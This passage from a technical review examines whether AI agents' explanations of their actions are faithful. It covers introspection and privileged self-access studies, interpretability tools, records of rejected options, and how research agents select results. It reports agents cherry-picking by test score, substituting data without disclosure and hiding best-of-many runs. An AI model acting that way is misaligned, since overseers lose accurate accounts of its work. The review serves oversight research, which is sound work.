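The evidence that reasoning drives action covers only text written before the action. A final report or an answer to a later question comes after the edit it describes, so it can't have caused that edit. It is faithful only if the agent still has access to what caused the edit and uses that information.

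### Whether a model knows itself better than another model does

If an agent can draw on its own activations, it should be able to explain its own behaviour better than another model could from the same text. Researchers call this advantage privileged access. To test for it, they usually give the agent and another model the same evidence about the agent's behaviour and have both predict what the agent will do. The agent should predict better if it has privileged access.

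Some results suggest that models have privileged access to facts about themselves. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and its predictions were better than those of a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) extends the approach to a model's internal workings, such as how its output changes when experimenters alter its activations or remove part of its input. After training, a model explained its own workings better than other models explained them, including more capable ones.

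*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests explanations that models gave without special training. Researchers measured how much a model's explanation helped a separate model predict its behaviour. They then substituted an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in every family tested. Part of this advantage may come from a model having seen its own reasoning text, but the Gemma 3 models, which write none, also showed it. Because the substitutes came only from other families, an explanation from a similar model in the same family might have helped just as much, since the two may share habits.

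Other experiments found that models had no advantage in judging themselves. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test in which models judged whether text came from a high or low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. They judged their own temperature no better than chance and no better than they judged other models'. Song and colleagues separately compared models' verbal judgements of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements didn't match its own probabilities any better than other models' judgements did.

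The newest negative result comes closest to the question an employee would ask an agent. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in models' responses to real users, then edited the prompts to find the cause. Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused nearly all the errors. In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because its instructions allowed no other text in the reply. Without that instruction, it pointed out that the file was missing.

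The researchers then trained models to predict from their own transcripts whether a given edit to the prompt would have changed what they did. Training improved the predictions considerably, and the improvement carried over to kinds of prompt the models hadn't trained on. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict both models, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Claude Opus 4.8, with only the transcript and no such training, performed about as well as the trained models. An outside reader could therefore explain these behaviours as well as the model that produced them.

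The studies disagree partly because they test different things. A model can be unusually good at predicting the effect of changes to its own activations but have no advantage in identifying which words in a prompt caused its error. Karvonen and colleagues compared only two small models, so their test doesn't rule out an advantage in larger ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

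These studies also don't closely resemble an agent explaining one edit it made in the middle of a long task. *From Features to Actions* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour is a sequence of states, actions and observations, all of which an explanation has to cover. Most of these studies' experiments concern a single response, where the model has a short and complete context. An agent that has lost its reasoning text or tool results would have less to draw on.

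### Whether a model can notice its own internal states

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested self-knowledge more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He added the pattern that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, to Claude models' activations. He told the models that someone might inject a "thought" in this way and recorded whether they noticed. Sometimes they reported an injection and named the concept correctly before any of their own output could have revealed it.

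Even when a model correctly detects an injected concept, it may invent details about it. Claude Opus 4.1 described one such concept as "overly intense", which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* says may be an embellishment with no basis in the model's internal state. An employee reading an agent's explanation would have no way to tell which parts were invented.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on large open-weight models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened, but they often couldn't identify the concept and named a common, concrete one instead. An agent with only this ability might detect that an edit had an unusual origin and still give the wrong reason for it.

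Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models detect interference with their activations. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. Macar and colleagues had found no false reports of an injection in open models across a range of prompts and dialogue formats. Both findings can hold, because a model that reports an injection whenever its state is unusual will make no false reports until a prompt alone produces an unusual state.

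Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the models, so success on such tasks doesn't require a model to examine its own activations. When the researchers removed the connection between the labels and the meaning of the input, the models' accuracy fell to nearly that of always guessing the most common label.

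Research on training models to report internal signals has not settled whether an agent's stated reason is the real one. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models that learned to report low-level signals in their activations, but says the results neither support nor refute privileged access in models without this training.

### Reading reasons from activations

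If an agent's explanation is unreliable, one might look for the real reason for its action in the model's activations, as interpretability research aims to do. Users of closed models such as Claude and GPT don't have access to the activations, but providers do, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three interpretability tools on behaviours whose causes they had found by editing prompts. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features, each with a short description. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in free-form text, and an activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. They had Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimate whether an edit would change the behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to one of the tools.

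None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool. The tools' outputs usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder produced a statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. If the employee knew that a model was representing both "unlisted suppliers" and "change the join", they would still be mostly unsure whether the first was the reason for the second.

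A published success with the natural-language autoencoder has a similar limitation. A model's calculator tool returned a wrong number, but the model reported the right answer without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model had worked out the answer while reading the problem and had trusted that over the calculator. A log can't record this kind of reason. But Claude Opus could guess the same explanation when Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to it without the cause.

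The same kinds of tool have helped investigators find secrets or habits that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Such narrow training tends to leave concepts in the activations that don't appear in the prompt, so they stand out. But ordinary behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, and a tool has to show which of the many things there mattered.

The negative result has limits. The researchers allowed the tools only to read activations, because altering them would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was meant to guess. They also chose behaviours whose causes could be found by editing the prompt. Interpretability is most needed where no such edit exists, for example to find out whether a model suspected it was being tested but did not write that down. For behaviours that an edit can explain, the researchers' own method is more direct.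 A complete investigation costs about one or two dollars and measures what changes the behaviour, without relying on the model's explanation or its activations.

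## Which alternatives were rejected

Editing a prompt and rerunning the model can show what would have changed an agent's choice, but not what else the agent considered. The log in the sales example contains one repair, the change to the join. Suppose the agent also considered adding the missing suppliers to the suppliers table, but decided against it because it assumed another team owned the table. An employee who knows that assumption is wrong might prefer that repair, but couldn't learn from the log that the agent had considered it.

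### Available, reachable and rejected options

An option is *available* if the agent could have taken it with the tools and permissions it had. Someone who knows the code can list available options without knowing anything about the run. An option is *reachable* if the model would choose it in some runs that start from the same context. An option is *rejected* only if the agent considered it during this run, before acting, and decided against it.

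The employee could find out which repairs the agent might have made by restarting it 30 times from the context it had just before it changed the join. In the invented results below, the agent could have made any of the four repairs.

| Repair | In the original run | In 30 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Change the join | Chosen | Chosen 21 times |
| Group unlisted suppliers under "Other" | Never considered | Chosen 9 times |
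| Add the missing suppliers to the table | Considered and rejected | Never chosen |
| Calculate the totals from invoices | Never considered | Never chosen |

The employee can fill in the last column by experiment, but not the middle one. Reruns estimate the model's probability of making each choice given the context, but they don't show whether the agent considered an option in the original run. They can't distinguish an option the model always considers and rejects from one it never considers, because neither is ever chosen. Conversely, the model often chooses the "Other" repair in reruns but did not consider it in the original run.

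Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each prompt. One model, when converting a user's code to MATLAB, replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same on other MATLAB prompts they tried, but never with R or JavaScript, and they attribute the behaviour to a strong default. A model can follow a default without considering any alternative. The researchers also mention stories whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording of the prompt. The model could have produced "Anna" from the first prompt or one close to it, but it would be odd to conclude that it had considered the name and rejected it.

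Reruns can also miss options the model could have chosen. An option it chooses 5% of the time has a roughly 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of never appearing in 30 runs. The log of a single run is even weaker evidence of the available options. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that the record of an apparently successful run may not establish whether another run would produce the same result.

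If the reruns include reasoning text, the employee can also count how often the model considers adding the missing suppliers. If it does so in 28 of 30 reruns, it probably did so in the original run. But this inference relies on what the model usually does, so it will be wrong if the original run was an exception.

### What a commit leaves out

Programmers who want the history of a decision usually look at a project's commits, which are saved versions of the code with messages attached. Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, argues that a commit preserves one result of a decision and loses the rest, including the rejected alternatives and the reasons against them. He calls what is lost the "Decision Shadow". Tools that write commit messages from the changed lines can't recover it because those lines don't contain it.

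Stetsenko proposes that agents use an existing git feature to add labelled lines to the end of each commit message. A line labelled "Rejected" names one alternative and the reason for rejecting it. Other labels cover the constraints on the decision, the agent's confidence, how easy the change is to reverse, instructions for whoever edits the code next, and what the agent did and did not test.

In his example, an agent repairs an application that drops users' sessions when their login credentials expire. The commit message lists two rejected repairs. One would have kept the credentials valid for 24 hours, which violates a security policy. The other would have renewed them on a timer in the background, which causes a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first. A later agent that reads these lines can avoid trying either again.

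A reader can check the stated reasons by looking up whether the security policy forbids 24-hour credentials and having an engineer work out whether a background timer would cause the race. Neither check shows that the first agent ever considered these repairs, so the reader has to rely on the agent's account for that. Because all the labels are optional, a missing "Rejected" line could mean that the agent considered nothing else or that it left the line out.

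Stetsenko's paper does not evaluate the proposal. He suggests comparing two teams on the same project for six months, with one team using the labels, and measuring outcomes such as how often agents propose an approach that someone has already rejected. The comparison would show whether the lines help later agents. They might help even if the first agent made up the alternatives when it wrote the message, as long as the objections were sound.

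### A record with a condition for reversal

A list of rejected options with plausible objections doesn't show that the choice depended on those objections. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, therefore asks agents to record what would have changed their choice, in a form that someone else can test. He wants to distinguish a decision from a rubber stamp, which he defines as "approval invariant to content". For example, a manager who would have signed any proposal is only rubber-stamping the one they sign.

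His decision record has five parts, which he illustrates with a choice of how users of a mobile app stay logged in. An access token is a credential the app sends with each request, and a refresh token lets the app get a new access token without another login.

| Part | Purpose | Content in the login example |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Lists the alternatives under consideration | A: short-lived access tokens, with refresh tokens renewed on use. B: long-lived access tokens. C: session cookies checked by the server, which expire after a week without use |
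| Recommendation | Names the choice and who made it | A |
| Rationale | Connects the choice to the alternatives | Tokens are the usual method for a native mobile app; a stolen token does more damage under B; C is simplest but suits a native app poorly |
| Confidence | Gives the degree of certainty and the grounds for it | Medium-high, because the team has never built token renewal that detects reuse |
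| Falsifier | Names what would reverse the choice | C wins if a security review requires revoked logins to stop working on the next request, or if a web client replaces the native app |

Some defects are visible without any test. In the example, the choice was first based on how often users would have to log in again. But A and C both allowed seven days, so this reason could not favour A over C, and Lumbroso later revised it.

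The falsifier is the part that agents most often get wrong. Lumbroso checked ten falsifiers written during real work under his format and found that all ten gave the consequences of being wrong. In the login example, such a falsifier would be that a mistake would lead to a week of migration and force every user to log in again. That may be true, but a reader can't learn from it what would make C the better choice, though they might work this out from the rationale.

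Even when a model names a proper condition, it can misjudge where its own choice would change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make simple predictions, such as whether a house with a given floor area and number of rooms would cost more than $1.5 million. They then asked each model to alter the facts so that its prediction would change, and tested the altered facts in a new conversation.

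The models usually named a change that worked but was much larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one above the threshold, it gave every feature the largest allowed value in 46% of cases. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models tended to change too little. On a task about people's incomes, the average share of alterations that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Instability does not explain most of these failures. For one model, 91% of the failed alterations also failed under all 50 rewordings of the task.

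These models are now old, and a numerical threshold is harder to find than a condition such as "if a web client replaces the native app". The results still give a reason to test a falsifier before relying on it. They also suggest that an agent may name a condition so extreme that a reader learns little about the choice, or one too slight to change the choice.

### The reconstruction test

Lumbroso proposes a test in two parts, which he calls a reconstruction test:

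1. A second reader, either a person or a model that took no part in the work, receives only the decision record and a proposed change to the task. The reader predicts whether the choice would change and points to the part of the record that supports the prediction.
2. The tester runs the same version of the original model afresh, once on the original task and once on the changed task. The model does not see the decision record in either run. The tester then compares the two choices with the reader's prediction.

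The first part alone would reward an agent for writing clear, specific reasons that had nothing to do with its behaviour. The second part compares those reasons with what the model does. If the model could see the record, it could follow the falsifier. The tester also needs the original task exactly as the agent received it. Lumbroso's convention keeps that task in the record.

If the model makes the recorded choice again on the original task, each prediction has one of four outcomes.

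| | The model changes its choice | The model keeps its choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader predicts a change** | The predicted change occurs | The predicted change does not occur. The condition may be invented, or the model may have been right to ignore it |
| **Reader predicts no change** | An unexpected change occurs. The record may omit a reason, the rerun may lack context, or the model may be unstable | The choice is stable, as predicted |

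Sometimes the model does not repeat its recorded choice on the original task. The tester reports this separately, because there is no stable choice to measure a change against. The tester also puts records that don't support any prediction in a separate category, since counting them as "no change" would give a vague record credit whenever the model's choice stayed the same. Lumbroso recommends repeated runs where the model's behaviour varies. A different model can't replace the original, because its choices would show only what it bases its own decisions on.

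### Four changes to the login task

Lumbroso works through four possible changes to the login task:

| Change to the task | Reader's prediction | Support in the record |
|---|---|---|
| P1. A security review requires revoked logins to stop working on the next request | Switch from A to C | The falsifier names this condition |
| P2. The team adds a web client and keeps the native app | The choice reopens, with no clear winner | The rationale relies on the client being native |
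| P3. The team has built token renewal with reuse detection before | Keep A, with more confidence | The stated uncertainty no longer applies |
| P4. The app's colour scheme changes | Keep A | Nothing in the record depends on colour |

P1 only requires the reader to look up a condition. P2 is harder because the falsifier covers replacing the native app but not adding a second client, so the reader has to extend the agent's reasoning to a case the agent did not mention. P2 is also hard to score, because the model will still choose something even if the choice reopens. Unless the tester decides beforehand what counts as reopening, P2 gives only a qualitative result.

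P4, which changes the colour scheme, is a control. If the model switches to C under P4, its choice may be unstable or depend on something missing from the record. If the model keeps A under P1, the condition in the falsifier may not have affected its original choice. But the model might add a check for revoked logins to A, which would meet the new requirement in a way the record did not cover. Lumbroso would report that result separately from an unchanged A.

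These are predictions about an illustrative record. Lumbroso has not run the second part on this example or any other. He reports that more than a thousand documents across about seventy projects follow the same convention, and says the next step is to run the test on them.

Lumbroso's accounts of real work are also illustrations. In one, an AI collaborator built a navigation strip for his lecture slides in three minutes. In another, several collaborators built a mobile app, and in a third, one set up a software project in an afternoon and wrote six decision records. Lumbroso was the only person delegating, reported the results himself, and had no comparison case without the records. He acknowledges that a skilled user might have done as well with a capable model under any method.

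A fourth case comes from his own project, but its record is public. A draft decision recommended switching off one option by default in a tool that frees disk space. A collaborator then checked the code and found that the option had been off by default since 2022. The final record keeps both the mistaken recommendation and the correction, so readers can see that the proposal was made and withdrawn. The collaborator was able to find the error because the recommendation depended on a claim that could be checked against the code.

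### What agreement establishes

If the reader's predictions match the model's choices, the decision record is a good guide to what the model does in similar situations. But Lumbroso states that agreement doesn't establish the cause of the original choice. Suppose the agent chose A because most of the tutorials in its training data use tokens, and then wrote the rationale about native apps. Under P1, it would probably still switch to C, because the task now contains a requirement that A does not meet, so the prediction would be correct even though the stated reason was false.

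Replacing the native app with a web client would test the stated reason more directly. If the model still chooses A, the choice probably did not depend on the client being native. If it switches to C, the native client does affect the model's choices, though it may not have affected the original run.

The reader may also predict correctly without learning anything from the record. An engineer who knows how login tokens work could foresee the result of P1 from a description of the three options. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a design that deals with this problem. A predictor P first sees the original input x, the model's answer y and the changed input x′. It then makes a second prediction with the model's explanation e added:

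first prediction = P(x, y, x′)

second prediction = P(x, y, e, x′).

The explanation is useful to the extent that the second prediction is more accurate than the first. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses a two-phase design, with both people and language models as predictors. In the login case, a reader who gets the same three predictions right (P1, P3 and P4) before and after seeing the rationale and falsifier has gained nothing from either. Lumbroso concedes that showing any benefit to oversight would require a comparison with a reader who has only the finished work and its evidence.

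An explanation can also make predictions worse. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of prompt edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they often included confident, specific but wrong claims about what would change the behaviour. A falsifier is also a specific claim about what would change the behaviour, so it could mislead in the same way.

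The test provides even less evidence about which options the agent rejected. None of the four changes to the login task would make B the best choice, so the results would be the same whether the agent had weighed B or added it to make the list look complete. A tester could add a fifth change that favours B. If the model then chose B, the tester would know that it can choose B on the changed task, but not whether the agent considered B on the original one.

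### Alternatives invented to fill a field

An agent that must list rejected options has a reason to produce some, whether or not it considered any. This objection applies to both Stetsenko's labels and Lumbroso's record, and a research system called *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the problem could arise. It displays a long agent run as a tree, with branches for the directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out. The agent repeats a cycle of five phases. In two of them, its instructions call for two or three "Deferred" lines, and in at least one of those two, it may omit the lines only if there was truly one plausible path.

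Across 28 runs, the trees contained an average of 22.2 deferred options and 6.2 ruled-out ones, over about 16 turns. The quota may have raised the number of deferred options, although an open-ended research task also leaves many real ones. Suh and colleagues do not report checking whether the agent had weighed the options before it listed them. When choosing a direction, the agent also had to state its selection before listing the discarded alternatives, so it may have thought of some of them only after choosing.

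The 14 researchers who used Atlas valued these lists. They gave it a median rating of 6.0 out of 7 for how well they could see the agent's decisions, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary chat window. The chat contained the same alternatives, but people had trouble finding them. Eight participants used the deferred and ruled-out options as ideas for further work. An invented option can serve that purpose as well as a real one, because an experiment's value doesn't depend on who thought of it or when, and it is misleading only as evidence of how carefully the agent chose.

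Where reasoning text from before the action exists, the best check is to look for each listed option in the text that precedes the first step towards the chosen one. If the agent wrote there that it could add suppliers to the table but that another team owned the table, it did not invent the option for the final report. The passage still doesn't prove that ownership was the real objection, because any stated reason can be unfaithful. If the objection in the list differs from the one in the reasoning, the reviewer should give more weight to the earlier one.

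The reviewer should also look for options that appear in the reasoning but not in the list. If an agent considered changing the number of rows the tests expect and left this out of its report, it omitted the alternative the employee would most want to know about. Options the agent tried and then undid are easier to find, because they appear in the record of tool calls.

An option that appears only in the list is suspect, but the reviewer can't conclude that the agent made it up. The agent may have considered it without writing it down, or a provider's summary may have left it out. Its absence is stronger evidence when the reasoning text is raw and detailed, and almost no evidence when the text consists of short entries like those Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found in ordinary coding sessions.

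Most of those sessions had no reasoning text. When there is none, the reviewer should read the list as the agent's present opinion about other possible repairs. The objections may still be worth checking against the code, and the employee may find a better repair among the rejected options. But a list of four rejected options isn't evidence that the agent considered four options, so the reviewer should check the chosen repair as carefully as they would without the list.

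For future runs, the employee can have the agent write its options before it chooses. In the Atlas study, the participants' tasks required the agent to generate four hypotheses in each cycle and then select two for experiments. The agent wrote the other two before making the selection, so a reader doesn't have to take its word that they existed. The instruction may lead the agent to think of options it would otherwise have missed, but those are still real candidates when it chooses. However, the agent could have settled on its favourites before writing the other two.

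## Which attempts were abandoned

An abandoned attempt differs from a rejected alternative in that the agent started on it, or at least settled on it, before giving up. Records show some abandoned attempts clearly and others not at all, depending on how the attempt ended:

- An *undone attempt* is one the agent made and then reversed, like the change to the time-zone setting in the sales example.
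- An *unlogged attempt* is one the agent made but for which no log survives, perhaps because it took place in an earlier session that someone has deleted.
- A *dropped plan* is something the agent had settled on doing but gave up before taking any action towards it.

Anyone who compares a complete log with the final files can find every undone attempt, because the log contains an action whose effect is missing from the files, though this can take a lot of work. Unlogged attempts and dropped plans appear in neither the log nor the files. Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers whose agents worked for under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had difficulty recovering what an agent had decided and why. Suh and colleagues also point out that follow-up questions help mainly when people already know what they are looking for. For example, a researcher who doesn't know that an agent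 narrowed six model families to two has no reason to ask about the other four.

An agent can report an unlogged attempt only if it still has the attempt in its context. Suppose an agent tries one analysis in each of 20 sessions and someone deletes the first 19 logs. In the last session, the agent knows no more about the earlier analyses than the reader does. The results of some attempts can also go unrecorded within a single tool call, as when a script tries 20 settings and prints only the best result. The script's code would show the other 19 settings, but not how they performed.

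Dropped plans leave a trace if the agent wrote them down. The session logs included the agents' plans, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could measure how often agents left planned steps undone. A missing step may still mean that the agent forgot it, found it unnecessary or achieved the same thing another way. If the agent never wrote the plan down, its later account is the only evidence that the plan existed.

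### The restored time-zone setting

The log in the sales example shows that the agent restored the time-zone setting after the tests failed, but not why. There are at least three possibilities:

- **Disproof.** The agent expected the tests to pass if the time zone was at fault, and concluded from the failure that it wasn't.
- **Change of mind.** The agent noticed something suspicious about the join and turned to that, without reaching any conclusion about the time zone.
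- **Tidying up.** The agent still suspected the time zone but restored the setting so that it could test the join separately, and never came back to it.

If the agent was tidying up, the employee may have a second fault to look for, and "Fixed the join; all tests pass" doesn't indicate that. A label like Monperrus's "revert" would record how the agent classified step 5, but the employee would still need to know whether the agent had actually ruled out the time zone.

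The failed tests did not rule out the time zone. A faulty join could make them fail whatever the time-zone setting was, and the agent had not run them before changing the setting, so it had no earlier result to compare. The tests later passed with the original setting, but they may not include any sales made close to midnight, when the time zone matters most. An agent could therefore sincerely report that it had ruled out the time zone and be mistaken. The employee can settle this by checking a few late-night sales. That would not reveal why the agent restored the setting, though the employee may no longer care about the reason.

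### How leaving out attempts changes a result

Omitting an attempt matters more when the agent chooses which of several results to report. Suppose it runs 20 independent analyses of pure noise and tests each at the 5% level, meaning that each analysis has a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. The chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or about 64%.

If an agent runs 20 analyses and reports only the one that succeeded, the result looks like a single test with a 5% risk of error, even though every number in the report may be correct. To correct for this, a reader needs to know how many analyses the agent ran. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0025. The result's p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if there is no real effect, would have to be below that.

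*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research agents, includes a task built on this problem. The agent receives the results of 12 experiments, one of which has a p-value of 0.031, and its supervisor tells it to report that one and suppress the rest. Corrected for 12 tests, the significance threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, so the result is no longer significant. If the experiments were independent and none had a real effect, there would be a 31% chance that at least one had a p-value of 0.031 or lower. The task's text gives the corrected threshold and describes the suppression as selective reporting, so an agent that answers well has not shown that it would disclose the other experiments unprompted.

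Reporting only the best run also inflates ordinary scores. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a software repair benchmark. An agent's score from one pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the least random setting. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 20 passes will on average be about 2.8 points above the agent's true score, which someone who saw only that pass could mistake for an improvement.

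Dropped plans can bias a result without adding any tests to the log. An agent might plan to compare sales by region, plot the data, see no difference and test for a difference between months instead. The log then contains one significance test, and counting tests would suggest that no correction is needed. Anyone relying on the result needs to know that the agent changed its plan after seeing the data. The agent can report this, and someone who reads the full log carefully might suspect it.

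People selected their results in these ways long before agents did, but each extra attempt takes much less effort with an agent. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest for agents that only analyse existing data. They can't run a new experiment to decide between two explanations, so further analysis tends to produce additional plausible explanations. The paper recommends using agents mainly to try to refute hypotheses, which would make failed attempts part of the results to report.

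### How research agents select their results

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests for such selection most directly. It studies Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. In this kind of research, a model learns from training data, the researcher chooses between models using validation data, and test data is kept for one final evaluation. Choosing a model because it did well on the test data inflates the final score, for the same reason that choosing the best of 20 runs does.

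Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 research projects. Within each project, the candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and left everything else unchanged. For each project, each system's selection mechanism chose ten times from the original candidates and ten times from the altered ones, making 200 choices in each condition.

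| Candidate chosen, ranked by training and validation scores | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate about half the time after the reversal, which would have made no difference if the mechanisms had ignored the test scores. This need not involve any intention to mislead, because both systems' designs let the selection mechanism see those scores. The experiment covers the choice of candidate, not how the finished paper describes it, and both systems used models that are now old.

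The same study found undisclosed changes of plan. Luo and colleagues had supplied a dataset and the code to load it, but both systems sometimes used only part of the dataset or generated their own data. In one run, Agent Laboratory's log contained the original plan and a stated reason for abandoning it, which was that a synthetic dataset would allow faster training or prototyping. The finished paper didn't mention the plan, the substitution or the reason.

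Later evidence is mixed. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarises InnovationEval, a study by the research organisation Epoch AI. The agents in the study made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. Once Epoch AI removed selection outside the task's scope, little of the claimed improvement remained.

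By contrast, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no evidence that agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in two case studies. Seven of 11 respondents had expected the agent to cherry-pick results or keep analysing the data until something looked significant. Instead, the agents began with more marketable claims and gave them up for negative results. Some of the study's collaborators objected that settling on a negative result too early was similar to gaming the task. A reader may therefore want to know why an agent abandoned a positive claim, even when the agent's paper makes modest claims. Two case studies can't show how common either behaviour is, and agents may report results more selectively when the task rewards a high score than when it poses an open question.

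### What a reviewer can detect

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these problems. For each of four faults, including selection by test score, they assembled 200 examples, half with the fault and half without. They inserted the rarer faults, such as training on test data, by hand. The reviewer judged each project first from the paper alone and then from the paper with the logs and code.

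| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all four faults | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Accuracy on selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Share of actual selection detected | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| False alarms where there was no selection | 25.0% | 27.0% |

The reviewer did little better than guessing when it had only the paper. With the logs and code as well, it found about twice as many cases of selection and raised almost no more false alarms, probably because it could compare the reported result with the experiments left out of the paper. It still missed a third of the cases. Because the reviewer received the logs and code together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Human reviewers might do better or worse.

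Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the logs and code of AI-generated research. To detect selection, a reviewer needs the logs of the unsuccessful runs as well as the reported one. A number can appear in the agent's files without supporting the claim made in the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims in agents' papers by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. They built a stricter program that tries to trace each number to the right result. Even a perfect version of that program would approve the best of 20 runs if the paper reported its score correctly, because the program doesn't check how many other runs there were.

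### Keeping failed attempts for later agents

A record of failed attempts also helps the next agent, which may otherwise repeat them. *PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026) describes a tool that records such attempts in a list kept with a software project. The dated entries are of five types: issues, attempts, fixes, decisions and notes. Each attempt belongs to an issue and has an outcome of "worked", "failed" or "partial". The tool only adds entries, but a person can edit the file by hand.

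Before changing a file, an agent is supposed to ask PROJECTMEM for warnings about it. The program lists up to three failed attempts on that file from the past 30 days. In Malo and Qiu's invented example, a payments service has a fault in the code that handles payment notifications, and the warning lists two failed repairs. One was a five-second lock that made the fault less likely but didn't eliminate it. The other filtered out duplicates by an identifier that turned out to repeat. The next agent can learn from these entries what went wrong, which it couldn't learn from a log that showed only two edits and their reversal.

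Malo and Qiu used PROJECTMEM in their own work for six months and collected 3,228 entries from 27 projects. Of the 427 issues with a recorded fix, 86 had at least one failed attempt before the fix. Malo and Qiu did not measure whether the warnings stopped agents from repeating failures, or how often agents saw a warning.

The list depends heavily on what agents choose to enter. Agents or developers wrote 94% of the entries deliberately, but the list doesn't show which of the two wrote each one. The instructions ask agents to record each attempt separately, but nothing prevents them from leaving one out. An optional field for marking that a new decision replaces an old one shows how easily information gets left out. When only the tool's technical description mentioned the field, agents and developers used it in 9 of 390 decisions. A user reported that the project summaries were filling up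 with contradictory decisions. After Malo and Qiu added the field to the agents' instructions, it was used in 4 of the next 119 decisions, though nobody knows how many of the 119 replaced an earlier one.

PROJECTMEM creates some entries automatically from git. These entries don't depend on the agent's memory, but they can misstate what happened. When a commit message indicates a revert, the program records a failed attempt. If the agent in the sales example had committed its time-zone change and then reverted it to tidy up, the change would be listed as a failure. A later agent might then leave the time-zone setting alone even if it was wrong. PROJECTMEM keeps plans in a separate file, which people and agents edit freely, because Malo and Qiu want the list to contain only things that happened. A dropped plan can therefore vanish from PROJECTMEM too, unless someone has saved an older version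 of that file.

An agent that records its attempts can still misjudge them. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared agents' verdicts on their own experiments with the logged results. In Chip-Bench, where agents improve a hardware design without seeing how the grader works, 20% of the experiments that agents judged to be no improvement had beaten the best result so far. In a competition to train a small language model faster, the figure was 1%. An entry marked "failed" is more useful if it includes the test and its result, so that a later agent can judge whether to try it again.

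## What information the agent relied on

A full list of an agent's attempts doesn't show what information the agent relied on for each one. The agent in the sales example had read the script, a wiki page on time zones, the output of the failed tests and the supplier's messages before it changed the join. Before accepting the new totals, the employee may want to know whether the supplier's messages influenced the change.

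### Four relations between an agent and a source

An agent and a source of information can stand in four relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Evidence in the sales example |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The agent could have opened the source | Its permissions covered the suppliers' invoices, which it never opened |
| In context | Text from the source reached the model | The log holds the text of the script and the wiki page |
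| Cited | The agent named the source in its account | The final report names no source |
| Influential | The source helped to bring about the action | Nothing in the log settles this |

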